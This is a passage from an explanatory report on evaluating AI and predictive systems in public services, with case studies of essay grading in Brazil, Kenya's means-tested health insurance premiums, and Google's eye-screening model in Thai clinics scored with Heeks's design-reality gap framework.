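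The economists randomly assigned the schools to three groups. In 55 schools, software gave students instant feedback on problems such as spelling and informal language, and a human grader gave a score and comments about three days later. In another 55, the software also gave the score and comments immediately, without a grader. The other 68 schools carried on as usual. The state gave laptops to schools in all three groups, so the trial measured the effect of the software rather than the laptops.

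Both versions raised essay scores by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, enough to close about 9% of the gap with private schools. With human graders, scores rose by 0.07 for grammar and structure, 0.04 for analysis and 0.16 for proposing a solution to a social problem, and the gains without graders were almost the same. One practice topic happened to resemble the official exam question, but students also wrote a separate essay on a different subject. The effects were similar, though less precisely estimated, when the economists analysed the two exams separately. They found no significant effect on other school subjects.

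This is a respectable gain. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) gives an estimate of 0.094 from a later version of the paper, compared with a median of about 0.05 for programmes aimed at students of this age. Peru's laptops produced no measurable gain.

According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, students in both AI groups discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers. The software seems to have taken over routine marking and left teachers more time to talk with students about their writing.

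Graders in the trial earned 3.50 reais (about $0.85) an essay. At five essays a year, with four in five students submitting each one, grading for the state's 30,000 final-year students would cost about $100,000 a year, plus the cost of hiring and supervising graders. The trial found no detectable improvement in scores from using them. But students with graders were more likely to rate the comments as very useful, and only 9% of teachers said their time was very insufficient, against 23% in the comparison schools, although differences in who answered the teacher survey may explain some of that gap. The state bought the version without graders from 2020.

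But the trial did not compare AI with the best non-AI alternative. No group of schools had human graders without the software, or more writing practice alone. Students in the comparison schools wrote 4.9 practice essays, and those in the AI groups wrote 1.4 to 1.6 more, which may explain some of the gain. A teacher could assign more essays without AI but would have to find time to mark them, and the software addressed that shortage of time. AI was therefore plausibly the cheapest way to get the result, but the trial did not test this.

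The results may also not apply to weaker schools. The state chose schools that a survey had shown were ready to adopt online technology. In the trial, 93% of schools had broadband, compared with 80% across the state, and only one school was rural.

### When rules are enough

Unlike marking essays, placing teachers is difficult because it involves choices about what the country wants, which can't be settled with past data. Sierra Leone's commission had to decide which schools should come first, how far a teacher could reasonably move and whether women should win ties. A model trained on earlier placements might have learned to reproduce the favouritism that the commission wanted to end. Written rules also let officials explain a decision to a disappointed teacher or member of parliament, and the rules are easy to change. Late in the process, the commission added a rule about matching teachers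 to schools of their preferred religion, without having to collect new examples or train a model.

Examiners can often agree on an essay's score, but they can't write instructions precise enough for ordinary software to score other essays. A learned model is useful when the input is free text, speech or an image, or when the decision depends on something nobody can yet observe, such as whether a patient will develop diabetes. It also needs enough past cases with reliable answers. Rules and models can work together, as in Ecuador, where predictions help teachers choose schools and a separate rule-based procedure assigns teachers to schools.

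Language models make the choice between AI and simpler tools less stark. An official can now ask one to help write a matching program or a set of screening rules, check the result, and then run it as ordinary software that doesn't depend on AI for each decision.

Where both approaches seem possible, a deployer can ask an experienced member of staff for the simplest rule they would defend, then run the rule and the model on the same past cases. The model can add value only where the two disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they disagree on 40 of 1,000 patients, and later tests show that the model was right on 30 and the rule on 10, so the model made 20 more correct decisions. If using the model for 1,000 patients a year costs $10,000 more than using the rule, each extra correct decision costs $500, and the deployer can compare that with what $500 would buy in test kits or nursing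 time.

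## Working out who pays for the system's errors

Counting correct decisions, as in that comparison of a rule with a model, treats every mistake as equally serious. But a clinic that tests a healthy patient loses a test kit, while a patient whose diabetes it misses can go blind. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall can still do more harm if its mistakes fall on people who can't cope with them. Kenya's system for setting health insurance premiums is a well-documented example. Anyone who understood its method could have predicted which households it would overcharge.

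### How Kenya sets premiums

In October 2024 the Social Health Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund, Kenya's state insurer since 1966. Under the old fund, employers deducted contributions from salaries, and workers without a payslip could join for a flat 500 shillings a month. The new law made registration compulsory and set the contribution at 2.75% of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about US$2.30) a month. allAfrica's guide to the scheme, *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), gives the same rate and minimum for November 2026.

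Deducting 2.75% from a salary is easy, but about 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy, and the government has no reliable record of what they earn. The Authority estimates their income with a *proxy means test*, which predicts how well off a household is from easily observed features such as its roof or toilet. Margaret Grosh, a World Bank economist, helped formalise the method in the 1990s, and countries including Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda have since adopted versions of it.

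Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, pieced together how the Kenyan version works:

1. Surveyors recorded what about 17,000 households owned and consumed, for a national survey dated 2021.
2. The designers fitted a linear regression to the survey. It gives each of 43 characteristics a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to each household's measured consumption per head. Urban and rural households have separate weights.
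3. A family that registers answers questions about its home and belongings, often with a community health volunteer helping.
4. The software applies the weights to the answers, and the family owes 2.75% of the result.

The government calls this AI, and it is a simple form of machine learning.

*SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), by Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom that worked on the same investigation, illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical farming couple. Owning a phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated monthly income and a radio adds 1,234, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. The couple earn 11,000 shillings, but the system estimates 18,500, so they owe 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

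### Why the poor pay too much

Suppose two families have the same roof, phone and radio, but one earns 12,000 shillings and the other 40,000. The model estimates the same income for both, the average for families like them, so the poorer family's bill is too high and the richer family's is too low. Across a whole country, poor households tend to earn less than others with similar belongings, and rich households more, so the system tends to overcharge the poor and undercharge the rich.

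The pattern has a formula. When designers choose the weights by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, the average prediction for households with true income y is

average prediction = m + R² × (y − m)

where m is the mean income and R² is the share of the variation in income that the model explains. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. The formula follows from a property of least squares, that the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. This makes the covariance between predictions and true incomes equal to the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of income. So a line fitted through the predictions, plotted against true income, has a slope of R² rather than 1. (If the true relationship is curved, the formula is an approximation.)

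Suppose that mean income is 30,000 shillings a month and R² is 0.4.

| True monthly income | Average estimate | Correct premium | Average premium charged | Charge as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 22,800 | 330 | 627 | 5.2% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 825 | 825 | 2.75% |
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 2,750 | 1,595 | 1.6% |

In this example, the premium is on average a flat fee of 495 shillings plus 1.1% of income. Under the law, the premium was supposed to be proportional to income, but the prediction makes it close to the old flat fee with a small income-related charge added.

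Officials could easily miss this. The overcharges and undercharges cancel out, so the total billed is the same as with perfect information. The obvious survey check, which compares each estimate with the average income of the households given that estimate, would not reveal the problem either, because households estimated at 22,800 shillings do earn 22,800 on average. The bias shows up only when someone groups households by their true income, which the Authority doesn't know.

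Kenya's model predicts the logarithm of consumption, so its errors are ratios instead of differences. The typical charge is the correct premium multiplied by (G ÷ y)^(1 − R²), where y is the household's actual consumption and G is the geometric mean of consumption, roughly what a typical household consumes. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the model and found an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. Those values imply the following charges, as multiples of the correct premium.

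| Household's consumption per head | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the typical level | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Typical | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Double | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Four times | 0.5 | 0.6 |

These multiples ignore the 300-shilling minimum and any rounding down, and individual households will vary widely around them. Cases in the survey fit the pattern. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County told surveyors they sometimes skipped meals. They also had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational schooling between them, and the rebuilt model would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

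Better data would raise R² and shrink the bias, but would remove it only if prediction were perfect. Statisticians can stretch the estimates away from the mean until the average error at every income is zero, but this also stretches the random errors. With an R² of 0.4, the typical error would grow by more than half, and some poor families would get larger bills than before. Designers can also cut every estimate by a third. In the first table, the poorest household would then owe 418 shillings instead of 627, but the fund would bill a third less in total. Designers can therefore choose, within limits, who bears the errors.

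### What the designers and officials knew

David Khaoya, a health economist at a consultancy that advised the Ministry of Health, worked on the early design. He told the reporters that the government had faced this choice and had prioritized assessing the rich correctly, even if that meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned that poor people who are overcharged can appeal and have the bill corrected, but a rich person will never report being undercharged.

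The argument is coherent, since people who are overcharged have a reason to report the error. But it relies on appeals working for the people with the least time, money and paperwork. The Authority uses a model because informal workers have no records of their income, so an overcharged street vendor has none to appeal with. If 60 of every 100 overcharged families know they can appeal, 30 do and 20 succeed, then 80 still owe too much. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Florence Atieno, a Nairobi woman who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant. The automated appeal line turned her down without giving a reason.

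Khaoya's reasoning also leaves out how unequal the two losses are. When the fund undercharges a rich household, it loses the difference. A poor household that can't pay an inflated bill may lose its hospital cover, although a separate fund pays for basic care at local clinics.

The Authority hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model before the launch. According to Africa Uncensored, which obtained its report, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income families and very few from the poorest areas. It was also out of date because the economy had suffered several shocks since surveyors collected the data. The consultants warned that without new data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

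No new national data existed, so they looked for adjustments. They proposed a model that first sorted households into low, middle and high income, then placed each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules would then move some households. For example, any household whose head was retired or out of work would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. At the end of September 2024, days before the launch, they reported "a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households". They did not guarantee that the model would be better overall, and said they could not give accuracy figures without current national data.

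Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the adjusted version and ran it on the 2021 survey, where it put 47% of households in the right band, compared with 54% for the original. Both tests could be right, because IDinsight had collected some data of its own. But a gain of 7% in one test and a loss in another is weak evidence for an adjustment meant to protect the poor. Kenya may never have used the adjusted version, since the Authority told reporters in November 2025 that it was using the original formula.

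The Kenyan Senate's *Report on the Consideration of the Social Health Insurance (General) Regulations, 2024* (2024) describes how a committee invited the health minister to three meetings, none of which she attended. A senior official came in her place but could not satisfy the committee. The ministry could not explain how the means test would measure ability to pay, where the 2.75% came from or how anyone could challenge an assessment. The committee recommended that the Senate annul the regulations, but the government launched the scheme three months later, under pressure from the top to move quickly.

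### The audit and the Authority's reply

The reporters published their audit in May 2026. They had asked the Authority for the model's details under Kenya's access to information law, and got an answer only after the country's ombudsman ordered one. The Authority released the formula and the list of characteristics but not the weights, so the reporters obtained the 2021 survey, fitted the formula to 80% of the households and tested it on the rest. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

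The model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. The reporters also measured the *exclusion error*, the share of poor households that the model classes as not poor. (An *inclusion error* is a better-off household that the model classes as poor.) Among the poorest 40% of households, the model placed 39% above that group. Among the poorest quarter, it placed more than half above that quarter.

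The model does better than chance. A lottery that labelled 40% of households as poor would miss 60% of the truly poor, and one that labelled 25% would miss 75%. Group size also matters when comparing Kenya's error rates with those of other schemes, because error rates rise as a scheme tries to pick out a smaller group. iAfrica cites Stephen Kidd, a development economist who found error rates of 82% in Indonesia and 90% in Rwanda, but these figures mean little without the size of the group each scheme targeted.

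The model more often failed to identify poor households that had electricity, were mostly female, lived in richer counties or were headed by someone who had finished secondary school. These households resemble ones that aren't poor. So do families whose income has just fallen, because the model estimates income from possessions, which change more slowly. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living, broke her leg and could no longer work or keep up her premium. Illness is one of the most common reasons for a sudden loss of income. Making the errors equal between men and women, or between counties, would not solve this, because poor people in every group would still pay too much.

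The audit has limits. The reporters tested a reconstruction, and the Authority may have added steps that it did not disclose. They also used answers that surveyors had collected, and people may be less truthful about what they own when they register for insurance.

The Authority replied within days. According to Nairobi Leo, the Authority said that the old fund had been much harder on the poor, that proxy means testing is accepted practice around the world, and that households can appeal. It also said that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each, to allow for overestimates.

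The comparison with the old fund is partly fair. A flat 500 shillings was 5% of an income of 10,000, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. A family on 10,000 shillings now pays less than before if the model estimates its income at less than about 18,200. But many families have not benefited. According to the Authority's own figures, reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026), 45% of assessed informal households are in the 300 to 500 shilling band and about 54% are in higher bands. Grace, a volunteer who helps people register in a poor part of Nairobi, told Africa Uncensored that most of them are assigned a premium of 650 shillings. Joining the old scheme was also voluntary for informal workers.

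The Authority stressed that 92% of these households owe 850 shillings or less. This is not evidence that the bills are correct, because a family that should pay 330 shillings but is billed 850 counts towards the 92%. Charging the lowest rate in each band would reduce overcharging, perhaps by a lot, and the audit may have missed some of that effect. The Authority could settle the question by comparing its bills with the measured consumption of a new sample of households, but its reply contained no error rates.

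Few informal workers are paying. At the end of March 2026 the scheme had 16.8 million principal members (people registered in their own right, not as dependants) and 4.78 million active contributors. About 4.2 million principal members had salaried jobs. If nearly all of them were paying through their employers, only around 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were paying.

The model did not cause all of this. The Institute of Public Finance (2025) notes that national insurance schemes around the world have failed to enrol all informal workers, because many can't afford the premium or don't think the insurance is worth having. Many households would not pay even an accurate bill, but inflated bills can only make it harder to persuade people to join.

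### The case against deciding by prediction

Some researchers think the problem is using predictions to decide about individuals at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction, as when a court uses a risk score to decide on bail. They argue that such systems usually fall short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their supporters promise, for reasons that better engineering won't fix.

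Several of these objections apply to Kenya's model, although it estimates present circumstances rather than the future. The model predicts a family's consumption, but what matters is how much the family can spare. IDinsight found that the people it judges differ from those in its training data. A family's belongings reveal only a limited amount about its income, whatever the method. People also find it hard to contest a score when nobody can tell them what produced it. Once they know which answers raise their bill, they have a reason to change those answers.

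Kenya has also seen this last problem in university funding. Since 2023 the government has used a separate means test to decide how much each student receives in grants and loans. In The Star's *Why the current needs-based university funding model fell short* (2026), an educationist said there was "a lot of cheating" on the forms, so some students who were not needy benefited and some needy students got no help.

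The usual reply is that every way of dividing people into groups makes mistakes, including an official's judgement, and that a model's mistakes are at least consistent and measurable. This is a good answer to critics who expect a model to be perfect, but it does not show that a particular model is better than a particular alternative. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the proxy means test with other methods.

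The harm from a wrong prediction depends on what happens next. If a model wrongly flags someone for diabetes, a blood test corrects the mistake before anyone prescribes a drug, and the patient loses an hour. A Kenyan family's estimate becomes its bill with no check in between. The same R² can be high enough for choosing whom a nurse should visit but far too low for deciding what a family must pay. A deployer can often keep the model but use it differently, for example to choose which households get a visit from someone who can lower their premium.

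### Flat rates, local selection and universal cover

A flat rate avoids prediction errors because nobody's income has to be estimated, but it takes a larger share of a small income. The size of the rate matters as much as the method. If everyone in the informal sector paid the legal minimum of 300 shillings, a family on 12,000 would pay 2.5% of its income, less than it would owe with a perfect estimate. The fund would lose money on families who now pay more, and might recover some of it if more people joined. To collect what it gets from 10 families paying 650 shillings, it would need about 22 paying 300, and it would have more people's treatment to pay for. Nobody knows how many would join at 300, but a trial in a few counties could show this.

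Local leaders could choose who pays less, since they know things a questionnaire can miss, such as who has just lost a job. From 2020, Kenya paid the insurance premiums of poor households and left counties to identify them. Some used a proxy means test, while others relied on volunteers and village elders. *Who Is Poor?*, a 2025 briefing by health researchers at KEMRI-Wellcome in Kenya, reports that chiefs, county officials and members of parliament influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed the fingerprint registration, and many never learned that they had cover.

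Central officials have not always done better. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of an earlier subsidy, launched in 2014 for orphans, disabled people, older people and poor households. A ministry chose the beneficiaries, and about 65% of them came from the wealthiest fifths of the population. Lighthouse Reports also cites studies in which proxy means tests identified poor households better than communities did. Any proposal to replace the model with human judgement has to address this evidence.

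Combining a standard electronic test with community checks, as KEMRI-Wellcome recommends, may work better than using either alone. In Kenya, a volunteer like Grace is already in the family's home when the premium appears. The Authority could let her lower an implausible premium by one band, with an inspector checking a random sample of the changes. Some volunteers would do favours for friends, but each favour would cost the fund at most one band.

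Tax-funded universal cover removes the need to estimate anyone's income, but it also gives free insurance to people who could have paid. In Kenya, the lost revenue may be smaller than it seems. Figures in Nation's *The good, the bad and SHA* show that salaried workers contributed 5.9 billion of the 6.7 billion shillings that the Authority collected in one month. Everyone else, including all the households that had gone through the means test, contributed about 12%. Treating millions of newly insured people would cost more than the lost contributions.

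In July 2026 President Ruto proposed replacing Kenya's means-tested student grants and loans with funding for everyone, after complaints that the test had put students in the wrong bands. Emmanuel Manyasa, an education researcher who had criticised the test as rushed and poorly validated, also doubted the replacement. He told The Star that the government already owed public universities about 21 billion shillings, and that no method of sharing out money works if there isn't enough of it. Likewise, if universal health cover came without the money to pay hospitals, families would no longer be overcharged, but their insurance wouldn't get them treated.

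### Setting a limit before seeing the results

Before testing a system, a deployer can list who loses from each kind of error and what those people can do about it. The list is short for Kenya's premiums.

| Error | Who loses | What they lose | Can they get it corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate too high for a poor family | The family | Food or rent money, or its hospital cover | They notice at once but may have no proof of income |
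| Estimate too high for a comfortable family | The family | Some money each month | Yes, they are more likely to have records and time |
| Estimate too low for a rich family | The fund and its other members | Part of the premium | Unlikely, as the family has no reason to report it |
| Estimate once right, but income has fallen | The family | Its cover, often when someone is ill | Only if the Authority accepts a change of circumstances quickly |

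The deployer can then choose a limit for the worst row. A specific harm is a better basis for this limit than overall accuracy, because a model can reach an accuracy target by doing well on the households in the middle. For example, the system should not go ahead if, after appeals, more than 10% of families below the poverty line would get a bill over one and a half times what they owe. The numbers should come from the people who would pay. Volunteers could ask a few dozen poor families what monthly bill would make them stop paying, and the deployer could set the multiple below that point.

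Testing this requires families whose consumption surveyors have recently measured in detail, and whose data the designers did not use to build the model. With 400 poor families, an error rate near 10% has a margin of about three percentage points either way. The deployer should also test a flat 300 shillings on the same families, since a model that meets the limit may still do worse than the flat payment.

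A limit also needs a rule for when nobody can measure the error rate. IDinsight told the Authority that it could not give accuracy figures for the adjusted model, so an official could not have checked it against a 10% limit. The safer rule is that nobody is billed using a model with an unknown error rate. Everyone would pay the minimum until a new survey shows how often the model is wrong and about whom, though the model could still produce estimates in the meantime.

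## Measuring the gap between the design and the place

An error rate measured in a test applies only under similar conditions. A program that reads chest X-rays well in a city hospital may do badly in a rural clinic with an older machine and frequent power cuts. Before relying on an accuracy figure, a deployer can compare the system's design assumptions with actual conditions in the clinic, school or office. Heeks developed a method for this comparison based on the design-reality gap, the mismatch he blamed for most failures.

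### The seven dimensions

Heeks (2003), in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, argues that the wider this gap is, the likelier a project is to fail. He looks for it in seven dimensions, whose initials spell ITPOSMO:

- *Information*: the data the system needs, and what people really go by when they decide.
- *Technology*: equipment, software, electricity and internet connections.
- *Processes*: the steps by which people do the work.
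- *Objectives and values*: what each group wants, including things nobody would write in a project plan, such as status or bribes.
- *Staffing and skills*: how many people there are and what they can do.
- *Management systems and structures*: who decides, who reports to whom and which rules apply.
- *Other resources*: mainly time and money.

The gap is between the design and the place as it is today. If a project plan promises broadband by next year, the technology gap is still wide, and someone has to be responsible for closing it.

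Heeks found wide gaps in a few typical situations. Designers often assume an office runs on facts and logic, when politics, emotion and habit matter more. The scientific information system that East African fisheries officials ignored had this kind of gap. Software written for private companies often fits a government badly, and a system designed for New Delhi is unlikely to suit Johannesburg.

Some gap is necessary, because a project that matched current conditions on all seven dimensions would change nothing. The worrying gaps are those that nobody has the means or authority to close.

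### Scoring a project out of 70

In the paper that contains the 35/50/15 estimate, Heeks turned the seven dimensions into a risk score. Assessors compare the design with the current situation on each dimension and give 0 points if the two match, 5 if they differ somewhat, and 10 if they differ completely and radically. The total ranges from 0 to 70.

| Total | Heeks's prediction |
|---|---|
| 57–70 | The project will almost certainly fail |
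| 43–56 | It may well fail |
| 29–42 | It might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure |
| 15–28 | It might be a partial failure |
| 0–14 | It may well succeed |

Every prediction of failure applies only if nobody acts to close the gaps. A high total is therefore a reason to change the plan first, and to decline the project only if closing the gaps would cost too much.

The bands end at multiples of 14, as they would if someone had divided 70 into five equal parts, so they were probably chosen for convenience and not drawn from records of which projects failed. Heeks tested the model itself on six cases from South Asia, Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East, which is too few to show that a project scoring 43 is more likely to fail than one scoring 42.

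### Google's eye-disease model in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can save a patient's sight. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that Thailand had 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The study tested a Google model on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to judge.

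Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the model with patients. Most of the team worked at Google. Over eight months they visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses.

Before the clinics used the model, nurses photographed each patient's eyes and made a first assessment. They emailed an ophthalmologist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and usually got results one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually heard back within days. Most nurses could recognise the disease but did not know how to grade its severity. The model was supposed to give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

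When the AI system worked, it sped up screening, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, to keep its answers accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Clinics sent patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease, and some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs.

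The share of patients with a rejected image can be higher than the share of images rejected. If each patient has one photograph per eye and rejections occur at random, a 21% rejection rate leaves about 38% of patients with at least one rejected image. If both of a patient's images tend to be rejected together, as they might in a dark room, the share is closer to 21%.

The software also had to send each image over the internet. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives the upload time as 60 to 90 seconds an image, so two eyes would take two to three minutes. A nurse at one clinic said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and "for the first two hours we could only screen ...". That is 12 minutes each, so slow uploads alone cannot explain the delay. Retaken photographs and the outages Engadget mentions probably account for some of the rest.

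During the study, the team changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved people unnecessary journeys, but it also gave specialists back some of the work the model was meant to do for them.

The nurses saw advantages too. They could tell a patient straight away that the result was positive and refer them sooner. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and several nurses hoped the model would back up those readings.

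### What has happened in Thailand since

Google's AI screened accurately for diabetic retinopathy in a trial in Thailand, so it is out of date to say that it failed there. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports the trial, which covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight. It caught about 91 of every 100 patients who had this severe form, against 85 for the retina specialists who checked the same images, with about the same rate of false alarms. Because a specialist checked every image as a precaution, the trial provides little evidence of how well the clinics would manage with the model alone.

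The trial referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor vision. If the same share of Thailand's 4.5 million people with diabetes needed an appointment, each of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists would have about 950 extra patients. Many of these people do need care, but the specialists' clinics could easily have the next shortage.

The clinics' practical problems outlasted doubts about accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, an April 2022 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, listed slow internet and camera trouble among the obstacles that still had no validated solutions.

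In February 2025, Google (2025) and the Thai company Perceptra announced a larger programme of free or low-cost access, with 1 million screenings for people in poorly served communities. Perceptra gives the period as ten years, which averages 100,000 screenings a year. More than 6 million people in Thailand now have diabetes, so the programme would reach fewer than two in every hundred of them annually. Google says its model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. In November 2026, the Thai health ministry and the drug company Bayer set a target of 4 million people for AI retinal screening, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook. The release does not name Google's model.

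Newer evidence also suggests that quick results can change what patients do. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist follow-up appointment. The Thai clinics were hoping for this benefit, and a clinic that rejects a fifth of its images loses much of it.

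### Scoring the Thai clinics

The table below applies Heeks's scale to the model as the nurses first used it. The scores are illustrative, and neither Heeks nor Beede's team assigned them.

| Dimension | What the design assumed | What the clinics had | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sharp, well-lit photographs | Hurried photographs, often in poor light; over a fifth rejected | 7 |
| Technology | A fast, steady connection to the cloud | Uploads of 60 to 90 seconds, and outages | 7 |
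| Processes | A result and a referral decision during the visit | Emailed batches and a wait of one to two weeks | 6 |
| Objectives and values | Nurses and patients want quick, reliable results | They did, though nurses resented referrals they thought needless | 2 |
| Staffing and skills | Nurses can photograph eyes and act on a result | They already took and assessed the photographs | 2 |
| Management systems and structures | A working route from clinic to specialist | Specialists mostly far away, and no universal electronic records | 4 |
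| Other resources | Patients can afford a second trip | Many lived far from an ophthalmologist or struggled to take time off | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **34** |

A total of 34 falls in the middle band, where a project might fail totally or might well be a partial failure. That describes the first months reasonably well.

The rows are more useful than the total because they show where to spend money. Running the model on a computer in the clinic might lower the technology score from 7 to 3, and a lamp and a blackout curtain might lower the information score by the same amount. Letting specialists review rejected images before anyone travels might lower the other resources score from 6 to 4. Together, these changes would bring the total down to 24, one band lower, without any improvement in the model's accuracy.

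A deployer could have measured the two widest gaps before the launch. They could have taken 100 photographs in the clinic's own room and run them through the software. If it rejected 21 of them, the true rejection rate would probably be between about 13% and 29%. Uploading 20 of the photographs at eight in the morning, when the queue is longest, would show whether the connection could handle the load. Both checks need only a few days and the vendor's permission.

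The deployer should also ask the vendor what makes the software reject an image as too poor to judge. With a lower quality threshold, the clinic sends fewer people away but the model makes more mistakes on blurred photographs. A vendor can therefore report high accuracy partly because the model rejects difficult images, so the accuracy figure means little without the share of images rejected.

### Chest X-rays in Zambia

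A deployer can close a gap by changing the place or by changing the design. In Zambia, a team changed the design when deploying CAD4TB, a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a first attempt to process the images in the cloud failed because there was too little internet bandwidth, so the team switched to running the software offline.

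Planners can check for such a failure in advance with simple arithmetic. Suppose an X-ray file is 10 megabytes and the clinic can upload 1 megabit a second. Each image then takes 80 seconds to upload, and one image each for 100 patients takes more than two hours, even if the connection never drops and nobody else is using it.

The magazine describes the case in one sentence, which is good evidence that bandwidth can stop a system but doesn't show how well the offline version worked. Offline software also needs a suitable computer at the clinic, someone to install updates, and someone to send results to the national programme. Going offline therefore lowers the technology score but may raise the scores for staffing and money.

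The article recommends changing the place, with development banks paying for fast, affordable internet across poorer countries. That would help many services at once, but a clinic with a tuberculosis programme to run next month can't wait for it. For a single project, changing the design is usually quicker and more within the deployer's control.

### Rating complexity with NASSS

Health researchers use another checklist, which rates how complex a technology project is rather than how far it departs from current conditions. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, called it NASSS, for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Non-adoption means the intended users never take up the technology. Scale-up means expanding a local project, and spread means repeating it elsewhere.

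Greenhalgh's team reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six technologies in British health and social care, including video appointments and GPS trackers for people with memory problems. They drew on 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews. Their framework has seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value to its makers and users, the staff and patients who have to adopt it, the organisation, the wider political and legal setting, and how all of these change over time.

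Assessors rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex. A simple domain is predictable and has few parts. A complicated one has many interacting parts that people can work through with enough effort. A complex one keeps changing unpredictably. In the team's cases, complicated projects were difficult but possible, while projects that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became part of ordinary care.

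The same problem can rate differently on Heeks's scale and in NASSS. A dark examination room in a Thai clinic is a wide gap on Heeks's scale but a simple problem in NASSS, because a lamp fixes it. Whether patients turn up at a hospital 100 km away might get a moderate gap score, but it is much harder to plan for because it depends on their work, the roads, their families and their fear of the diagnosis.

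NASSS covers the illness itself and the effects of changing conditions, both of which Heeks's list leaves largely to the assessor. His list has a separate item for time and money. NASSS grew out of British cases, where researchers could mostly take electricity, internet access and drug supplies for granted, so a deployer using it in a rural clinic should ask about these separately. It makes sense to score the gaps first, then use the NASSS ratings to judge which of the wide ones a project team could realistically close.

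### How far to trust the total

If an assessor had scored every row one point lower, the Thai total of 34 would have been 27, in the band below. Changing every row by up to two points either way gives totals from 20 to 48, which cover three of Heeks's five bands. His later paper, *Health information systems*, describes the model as a pilot-tested tool for assessing risk. The prediction attached to a band can't be stronger than the evidence on how often such projects fail, which is thin.

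Adding up the points also hides a single fatal gap. A cloud-based tool in a clinic with no internet connection could score 10 for technology and 0 for everything else. Its total of 10 would put it among the projects that "may well succeed", although it could not run. A deployer can avoid this by checking the highest-scoring row before the total and delaying the project until someone has a funded plan for any row that scores above, say, 7.

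The score also depends on who gives it. A company's sales team will probably see smaller gaps than a nurse, and a patient who loses a day's pay for a repeat visit would score *other resources* above 6. The University of Manchester's study questions for Heeks's 2002 paper, *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, include whose design and whose reality the gap compares. An Indian study, *Assessment of e-government projects*, found the analysis useful but inadequate for large government systems, and proposed adding a separate study of the groups that supply a service and those that use it.

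Averaging the assessors' scores would hide useful disagreements. Barata, Cunha and Melo Santos (2018), in *Mind the gap*, used a questionnaire to compare how hospital managers and service staff judged the same information systems. A deployer can make a similar comparison by having each group score alone and then discussing the rows where they differ most. If managers give processes a 2 and nurses give them an 8, somebody has misunderstood how the work is done, and it is more useful to find out who than to agree on a 5.

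Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers often apply the model to projects they already know have failed, and anyone looking for a gap in a failed project will find one. A fair test would have assessors score projects before launch, seal the scores and compare them with the results some years later.

### Finding the causes

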